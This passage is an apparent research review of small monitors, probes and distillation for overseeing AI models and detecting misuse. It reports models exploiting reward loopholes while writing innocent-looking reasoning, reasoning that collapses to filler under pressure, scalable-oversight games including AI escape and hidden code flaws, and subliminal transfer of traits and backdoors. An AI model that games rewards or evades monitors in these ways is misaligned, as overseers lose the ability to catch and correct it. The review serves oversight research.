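Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models usually did better, both on replies like those in training and on paraphrased or translated replies. In the researchers' theory, this is because training an explicit model to raise the score of "the answer is four" also raises the score of "it's 4" if the two have similar internal summaries. The same training makes an implicit model more likely to produce those particular words, which may not raise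 the score of a reply that uses other words and can even lower it.

A rival explanation was that an implicit model has a harder job, because it has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this with a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. The puzzle was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, even though it couldn't produce any correct routes, so it hadn't needed to learn to solve the puzzle in order to check solutions.

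Both kinds of reward model train the whole language model and have nearly the same number of parameters, so the simpler one's success is weak evidence for limiting capacity. Its linear layer changes which rules are easy to learn, much as the choice of directions did for probes, but barely changes how many the model could fit. The advantage also disappeared when the test moved from general conversation to mathematics and code, where the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. A developer choosing between them would have to know which kind of shift to expect.

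### A reward model with 400 million parameters

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the better of two replies, found that reward models trained with DPO clearly improved with size. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, used the same benchmark to test how well a small model could score with careful training. The models have 150 or 400 million parameters and read text in both directions, unlike most chatbots, which read from left to right. Each model is given the question and both replies, and fills in a blank at the end with the number of the better reply.

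Pan trained specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and a single generalist on all the data together.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 400 million | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Specialists, 150 million | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Generalist, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

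The larger specialists matched a model 175 times their size on reasoning and came close on safety, but they were well behind on chat. Narrowing the task helped more than adding parameters, since even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the generalist overall. The best results on reasoning came from limiting the training by freezing some layers and allowing only restricted changes to the rest, which suggests that the small model already had much of the ability it needed.

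The comparison favours the small models because they saw both replies at once, while the benchmark normally has a reward model score each reply separately. Pan also measured only accuracy on fixed pairs of replies. The reasoning judges that Raychev and colleagues trained did well on that kind of test but then trained worse policies, so these scores don't show that a tiny reward model would remain reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

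## Experiments on small and distilled language models as monitors

Some developers trust a weak language model as a monitor because they think it is unable to scheme, but that is separate from how well it generalises. A small language model also lacks the knowledge that the probes and bottlenecked reward models kept from the large models they were built on.

### Cheating that leaves no trace

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained language models on maths problems with a loophole. In one version, the ID shown before each problem was the right answer. In the other, the scoring program accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit both loopholes, usually while writing out reasoning that looked normal. The researchers labelled the cheating by changing the problem ID to a wrong answer or correcting the scoring program, then checking whether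 the model still succeeded.

They then asked Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to read the reasoning and judge whether it was genuine. Across eight cheating models, the larger monitors caught more of the cheating, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor did little better than the 14-billion one. The stronger cheating models were harder to catch, which Wang and colleagues attributed to their better-written reasoning. Even these stronger models were much smaller than the largest monitor.

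A bigger monitor can't help much if the reasoning contains no evidence. With the second loophole, for example, a model could work through a problem in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. Monitoring worked better when cheating took some effort. When the researchers replaced a planted answer with a calculation that gave the same number, the model had to write out some of the working, which the 72-billion-parameter monitor could spot.

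Wang and colleagues' own detector cuts the model's reasoning off at different points, forces an answer, and measures how early the answers start to earn the reward, instead of using a monitor to read the reasoning. A model that copied the answer can give it almost immediately, while one that solved the problem needs most of its reasoning. On one set of maths problems, this detector reached an F1 score of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. (F1 combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct.) So the detector picked up at least some of the cheating that the monitors missed when reading the text.

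Stronger models can be as easy to monitor as weaker ones, or easier. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used one monitor to detect when planted cues had influenced the answers of Qwen3 models. The monitor scored 35% on both a 4-billion-parameter model and a 235-billion-parameter one. After the researchers trained the models to write more faithful reasoning, its score rose to 61% on the smaller model and 70% on the larger one.

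### More time to think

A developer who wants to keep a monitor small can let it reason for longer before it answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, studied this at OpenAI. They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

share of bad cases flagged × share of innocent cases passed.

A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and passes 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike F1, this score doesn't change when bad cases become rarer, so it can be used to compare watched models fairly even if they misbehave at different rates.

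Their tests are of three kinds:

- In some, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the model.
- In others, a problem has only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- The rest have outcomes that reveal what happened. If a program passes the tests for an impossible task, for example, the model must have tampered with something.

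When a weak monitor watched a strong model, giving the monitor more time to reason improved its score. The score rose more steeply with reasoning time when the monitor could read the strong model's reasoning as well as its actions. Longer reasoning can therefore make up for some of the performance lost by using a small monitor, without adding parameters, though each run takes more computation.

Guan and colleagues also found that longer reasoning in the watched model usually made it easier to monitor. In the experiments with filtered records, however, a monitor caught far fewer side tasks when Claude reasoned at length. Most of Guan and colleagues' tests used GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting as the monitor, and it may cope better with long records than the monitors in the filtered-record experiments did.

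Developers can also limit the capacity of the model being monitored instead of the monitor's. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match the abilities of a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but used more computation in total.

Monitoring of this kind depends on the model's reasoning staying readable. When the researchers rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its monitoring score dropped sharply. Most of the drop came from much shorter reasoning, which in some cases shrank to a single filler word like "Weasel".

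Like the monitors that read filtered records, the monitors in these three studies hadn't learned their task from labelled cases, so the results are evidence only about their competence.

### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model. They treat oversight as a game between the two and borrow the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a rating. The chance that the overseer wins is

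1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and both depend on the game. Engels and colleagues relate these to a model's general ability, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. In their model, a game rating is flat while general ability is too low to play the game properly. Above some threshold g₁, it rises in a straight line,

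game rating = starting rating + α(general rating − g₁),

where α is the number of game points gained for each general point. It levels off again once a player is as good as the game allows.

They tested this on a simple game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The ratings roughly followed the predicted shape and levelled off among the models that had found the winning strategy.

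The researchers then had language models play four games closer to real oversight. The last column of the table gives the overseer's estimated success rate when its opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability. With a gap that size, people would prefer the opponent's answers about 91% of the time.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as ability grows | Opponent's rating as ability grows | Success at a 400-point gap |
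|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer playing at random in the other three games almost never wins.

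The success rates in the table are low even though they assume oversight in stages, with the best number of steps for each game. In each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Suppose that the overseer would be 300 points ahead in the game if both sides had the same general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both sides. An overseer whose opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability is then 100 points behind in the game and wins 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead in each and wins each 64% of the time, so it wins both 41% of the time.

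These figures are extrapolations from straight lines fitted to the results, so their decimal places shouldn't be taken seriously. The models were also playing a role the researchers assigned them. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better because more of their hidden flaws worked, and a working flaw from a stronger opponent was no harder to spot than one from a weaker opponent. The opponent's steep line therefore measures programming skill more than skill at hiding flaws.

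A small recent model can outperform a large old one, so a gap in general ability isn't the same as a gap in size. The slopes suggest that replacing a strong monitor with a weaker one would reduce oversight performance only slightly in a game like Backdoor Code, where the overseer's line is nearly flat, and more in debate and Mafia.

### Training a small monitor for the job

These ratings come from general-purpose models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small models, of 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters, solely to monitor. Each monitor reads a task, another model's reasoning and a description of what to look for, then estimates the probability that the description applies. The description can be as specific as whether a particular claim by an authority pushed the model towards answer B, or as broad as whether the model gave in to outside pressure.

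The main monitor, with 4 billion parameters, learned from 17,812 such questions about 8,796 pieces of reasoning. The questions cover 11 categories, including deception, sabotage, privacy and whether the model followed its instructions. The researchers tested the monitor on 32,222 questions from different benchmarks, so the test involves a real shift from the training data. They measured its performance with Guan and colleagues' score, multiplied by 100.

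Each cell in the table gives the score with specific descriptions, then with broad ones. The last three models are general-purpose and received the same information in a prompt.

| Monitor | All 11 categories | Deception | Reward hacking | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion, trained | 62.5 / 61.9 | 63.0 / 60.2 | 40.5 / 43.2 | 95.2 / 94.6 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, trained | 69.6 / 66.8 | 48.7 / 46.1 | 18.0 / 40.9 | 85.5 / 66.1 |
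| Qwen, 9 billion, trained | 72.5 / 66.7 | 47.0 / 39.5 | 35.7 / 18.8 | 84.3 / 59.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, prompted | 68.3 / 55.1 | 59.2 / 55.7 | 40.6 / 2.8 | 91.6 / 77.1 |
| Grok 4.6, prompted | 66.4 / 52.5 | 64.7 / 54.2 | 34.4 / 5.9 | 95.2 / 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 53.5 / 52.6 | 41.1 / 64.8 | 11.4 / 57.6 | 44.6 / 51.8 |

On average, the 4-billion-parameter monitor narrowly beat the best general model with specific descriptions and easily beat it with broad ones. Narrow training can apparently make up for a large difference in size. But on deception, reward hacking and sabotage, which matter most to someone worried about a dangerous model, at least one general model always did better than the monitor.

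It is unclear how much of the average gain came from training. Yan and colleagues didn't measure this directly by testing the same small models without training. They also used validation data to choose a threshold for each trained monitor, while the general models answered yes or no. A general model that ranks cases well but flags too few would therefore get a low score. A language-model judge supplied some of the labels in both training and testing, so the trained monitors may have gained partly by learning how such judges apply the criteria.

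The effect of size is easier to isolate because the two Qwen monitors had the same training data and recipe. More than doubling the size added 2.9 points with specific descriptions and nothing with broad ones. On deception, reward hacking and sabotage, the smaller Qwen monitor did better than the larger in five of six comparisons, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama monitor beat both in all six.

This is weak evidence that small overseers generalise better. Llama differs from Qwen in much more than size. The sabotage test has only 137 pieces of reasoning, and each monitor uses one threshold for all 11 categories, so a threshold that happens to suit one category can produce a large difference in another. The smaller monitors also had plenty of capacity to memorise. Training adjusted about 21 million parameters in the 4-billion-parameter monitor, or roughly 1,200 for every training question.

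This monitor beat both general models in 13 of 16 comparisons on reasoning written by two models that hadn't contributed to its training data. It did less well when another model rewrote the reasoning to remove obvious clues while keeping the meaning. Its average score with broad descriptions fell from 66.8 to 56.4, and its score for detecting sycophancy (deferring to a user or an authority) with specific descriptions fell from 74.7 to 34.0. It had apparently relied on explicit wording to detect sycophancy. The general models weren't tested on the rewritten reasoning, so it's unclear whether a larger monitor would have done better.

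### What a student leaves behind

Developers can also make a small monitor by distillation, training a student model to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs. The student could be easier to trust if it learned to judge like the teacher without acquiring its dangerous abilities.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a student model can sometimes not learn some of its teacher's abilities. They studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose an unwanted ability. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

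In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. For comparison, they trained an ideal model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two students to copy the ideal model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the ideal model. The researchers then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the fastest recovery. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the ideal model. So two models can behave almost identically even though one retains an ability that the other never had.

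An ideal model isn't normally available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model and then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on it. They also used this method to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. It worked less well when unlearning had poorly separated the two pairs of operations in the teacher.

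Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper method that damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. A higher α makes the ability harder to recover but requires more training to repair the rest. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

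The loss of competence was clearer on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B. The resulting model was harder to retrain, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data to repair it. If a developer already plans to distil a model, adding the unlearning step first takes little extra compute.

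The students in these experiments lost the unwanted ability because their teachers' outputs showed too little of it to learn from. Lack of capacity doesn't explain the loss, since the students were the same size as their teachers. A developer who wants a monitor without some ability might therefore do better to control what the teacher's outputs contain than to rely on a small student being unable to learn it.

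### What a student may pick up anyway

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained on a teacher's number sequences or computer code picked up the teacher's trait, such as a liking for owls, even after researchers had filtered the data.

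Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student to match the teacher on any data moves its weights in roughly the direction that the teacher's weights had moved, so the student tends to acquire the teacher's other changes too. Their experiments supported this, since traits didn't pass between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that shared starting weights are necessary, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the hidden signal.

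Later experiments contradict the claim that models must share starting weights for traits to pass between them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models that differ in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Transfer can also work in only one direction. So a developer can't assume that a difference in size protects a small monitor from a large teacher's traits.

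A teacher model can pass more than simple preferences to a student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained a student from the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the student's explained 38%. The paper also found that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, can pass to a student.

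The signal that passes a teacher's traits to a student seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training mostly prevented the transfer. This is more precise than making the student smaller, but developers can only find the tokens if they know which traits to compare.

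Letting the teacher give only a score may not stop it from passing on its traits either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge with a hidden trait scored a student's own answers, and the student picked up the trait from the scores alone. An overseer can therefore pass its traits on to the model it helps to train.

The unlearning results are compatible with this. Lee and colleagues' most resistant students started from random weights, where the original theory predicts little hidden transfer, while the student that kept the old weights relearned fastest. They also tested how quickly a suppressed ability came back, rather than whether an active preference had spread. Starting from random weights and paraphrasing the teacher's text are probably still useful precautions, but neither rules out hidden transfer.

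The argument that a weak monitor is safe because it can't plot depends on the monitor's origin as well as its size. A monitor distilled from the kind of model developers distrust may be less able to plot than its teacher, but it may have picked up some of its teacher's preferences.

No study seems to have varied only the size of a distilled monitor and tested it under distribution shift. Yan and colleagues' comparison of the two Qwen monitors comes closest, but it covers only two sizes and uses labels from a mixture of sources instead of a single teacher. A proper test would distil the same teacher's verdicts into several sizes of one model family, train each size more than once, and check them on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. It would also report Clymer and colleagues' elicitation ratio for each size, to separate generalisation from competence. In weak-to-strong experiments, larger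 students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so the smallest student would not necessarily do best.

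## Small monitors in deployed products

Several companies run small monitors on live traffic, and a few have published tests of them. The most detailed tests come from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on their findings when it added such probes to Gemini. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both can sound like ordinary programmers.

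The training data contained five kinds of prompt:

- ordinary chat and coding requests;
- harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened;
- short requests for help with an attack;
- harmless conversations about security;
- conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious.

The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The ordinary requests came from another Google product and were all about coding. Four kinds of test prompt had no counterpart in training: long harmless prompts, long prompts containing an attack, published jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had disguised. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. They also set each probe's threshold using only short prompts.

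### Adding up evidence across a million tokens

A probe has to turn the activations at every token into a single score for the prompt. The linear probe in these tests was mean-pooled, which means that it scores each token and takes the average. With n tokens, activations x_j at token j and learned weights w,

score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j.

The attention probe also learns which tokens matter. A small network first converts each token's activations into another list of numbers, y_j. A learned vector v then gives the token a score, and a second vector q determines how heavily it counts:

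score = Σ e^(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ e^(q · y_j).

The probe has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their scores. The rolling-window attention probe does the same calculation within every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

An example with invented numbers shows why prompt length matters. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, harmless tokens score −1 each, and the monitor flags any prompt with an overall score above 0. With 50 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 1.5, so the linear probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the request. An attention probe that weights harmful tokens 1,000 times as heavily gives the short prompt almost 4 but the long one about −0.7, because the harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones. The rolling-window probe gives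 both prompts a 4, since at least one window lies entirely within the request.

The results followed this pattern.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
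| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error averages nine error rates. Kramár and colleagues give the weights as 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but their published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. At that weight, missing 88% of long attacks adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the attention probe's score, which is still 3.53%. With a weight of 5, the linear probe, the selected probe and Flash would score about 12.3%, 4.2% and 3.1%, and their order would not change.

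### Structure mattered more than capacity

The two linear probes in the table have the same number of weights and were trained the same way, but the second takes the highest running average over the prompt instead of the overall average. That change alone reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%.

The running-average probe also caused many more false alarms, flagging 13.6% of the long harmless prompts compared with 0.5% for the ordinary linear probe. A long prompt gives it more chances to make a mistake. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would trigger one 59% of the time. Its weighted error was higher than the linear probe's because false alarms on ordinary traffic count so heavily. It also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security, but those count for much less. The rolling-window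 attention probe avoided most of these false alarms while still catching the long attacks.

Its window adds no trained weights, so the improvement over the attention probe didn't come from extra capacity. Doubling the number of heads from 10 to 20 didn't help either, with a weighted error of 2.74% compared with 2.64% for 10 heads. The researchers saw little or no overfitting even after 1,000 passes through the training data, so a tighter limit would have had little memorisation to prevent.

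The attention probe already had enough capacity to handle long prompts. When the researchers included long prompts in its training, it missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory. The rolling window achieved a similar result with training on only short prompts.

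In the short training prompts, a rule that averages the evidence works almost as well as one that looks for a harmful passage. The rolling window prevents a probe from learning the averaging rule, much as the small filters of a convolutional network kept it from telling stars and moons apart by the corner they were in. The designers needed to know about the problem with long prompts before they could choose this limit on the kind of rule a probe can learn. They also picked the final design after comparing results on the test data.

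The window didn't solve the other shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of the conversations that turned malicious and 42% of the disguised attacks, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. Flash was only prompted, though, so it isn't a trained alternative to the probe. Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model with the same prompt, missed 55% of long attacks. But the largest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a slightly worse weighted error than Flash, so, as in some of the monitor-size comparisons above, larger models weren't consistently better.

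### Passing on the doubtful cases

A probe with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks. At its error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts.

A cascade reduces this problem by using the probe for clear cases and a larger model for doubtful ones. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the larger model for a decision. The developer can set the upper threshold high enough to make false alarms rare, and the larger model can still catch some of the less obvious attacks.

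Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, passing on 8% would cost about one twelfth as much as checking them all with Flash, so the two figures may refer to different thresholds, or the prompts passed on may have been shorter than average. The probe adds almost nothing to the total cost, because it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

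Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe classified some clear cases more accurately than Flash did. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The evidence that a cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than Flash alone.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

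### Anthropic's two stages

Anthropic's cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks replies as the model writes them, while Google's tests covered only prompts.

The first stage is a linear probe. In training, it averages scores over 16 tokens at a time rather than over the whole exchange, and in use it keeps a running average. The training loss also gives more weight to the passages that score highest, which matters because each label covers an entire exchange. If two conversations share a harmless opening but only one becomes harmful later, an ordinary loss would push the opening's score towards 50%. The weighted loss lets the probe give the opening a low score and raise it if the conversation becomes harmful. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and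 using both worked best.

The probe also did better when it used more of the model's layers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when it used every layer, and using fewer always gave worse results. A probe that uses more layers has more weights as well as more information, so these results favour a larger probe but, as in the FIBS experiments, don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the information. Training on more than about a quarter of the available data didn't improve the results further.

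An earlier Anthropic paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a linear probe matched a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and added almost no computation. In the newer study, the probe stopped more attacks than a very small language model and almost as many as a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic had fine-tuned, which was about three times the small model's size. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

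The larger of the two language models did better. Both had learned from similar data, so this is one of the few comparisons from a company that help show the effect of model size. The probe was trained on the scores of a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, a form of distillation, though training it on the original labels worked about as well.

The probe and the language models also made different mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two language models' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two language models. A small monitor can therefore be useful alongside a larger one even if it is less accurate, as long as it fails on different cases.

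In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic ran it for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. An earlier cascade, with a small language model as its first stage, flagged 0.036% of traffic but needed about eight times as much computation.

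People paid to attack the new system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That was the lowest rate of any version, but a single discovery is weak evidence of improvement. The earlier cascade had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none almost half the time.

### A probe that remembers

A probe that looks only for the worst short passage can miss harm that depends on what came before. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use a probe with a memory to monitor Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. At each token, the probe compresses 5,120 activations to 64 numbers, uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, and computes a score from the memory. The probe has about 350,000 weights.

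They trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks of conversations with AI agents, each containing one request, action or explanation. For comparison, they trained a probe with no memory that uses more than 650,000 weights to compress the activations to 128 numbers. The probe with a memory was better at finding harmful chunks despite being smaller. The two did about equally well with 10,000 chunks, but the memory helped more as the data grew, and results were still improving at a million.

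The researchers then compared the probe with Kimi K3 prompted to judge the text. They set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. The gap was much smaller for whole conversations, where the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred.

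The larger models did better on other kinds of data. Alfano and colleagues tested isolated requests, which look quite different from the long conversations the probe was trained on. At low false-alarm rates, Kimi K3 and two other language models separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probe did. The language models also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions, at most 0.09% compared with 0.56% for the probe, although they judged whole sessions instead of checking every token. These results are consistent with the probe having specialised in its training data, but the language models had no equivalent training, so the comparison can't show whether the probe's small size was responsible.

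With the stricter of two thresholds, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations in the synthetic data but 72.7% of those from deployment, even though the training set included both kinds of data. A company that tested only on synthetic conversations would have overestimated how well the probe works on real traffic.

### What the companies can't easily measure

The companies kept these monitors small mainly to save money and avoid delays, so they had little reason to test whether smaller monitors generalise better. Google's comparisons don't isolate capacity, because Google compared trained probes with prompted language models, and the probes also differed from one another in structure.

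Reliable labels are also scarce in real traffic. A company can count the requests its monitor flags, but it can't count the attacks the monitor misses without checking the unflagged requests. Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate doesn't measure how many flagged requests were harmful or how many harmful requests the system missed. Google's long attacks were synthetic, which made their labels easier to obtain but may have made the attacks unlike real ones.

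Using a language model to label real conversations can also make a test less reliable. When Alfano and colleagues' labelling system couldn't reach an answer for a chunk, they excluded that chunk from the test as well as from direct training. This probably removed many of the ambiguous cases that a deployed monitor has to judge. When they read some of the probe's apparent false alarms in harmful conversations, many seemed to contain real harm that the labelling system had missed.

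Companies also decide which results to publish, so the public results may not represent how the monitors in use perform. A company can keep this control even when outsiders do the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Their review was about the risk from misaligned models, not these misuse monitors. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer to test its claims about its monitors, and mention a first pilot with OpenAI.
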